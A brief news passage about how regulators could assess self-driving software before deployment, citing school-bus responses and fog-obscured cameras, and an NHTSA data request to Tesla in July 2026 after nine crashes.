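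A review could still examine what a company can measure beforehand, such as how its cars respond to a stopped school bus or how often its software fails to detect that fog has obscured the cameras' view. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on the camera problem in July 2026, after nine crashes.
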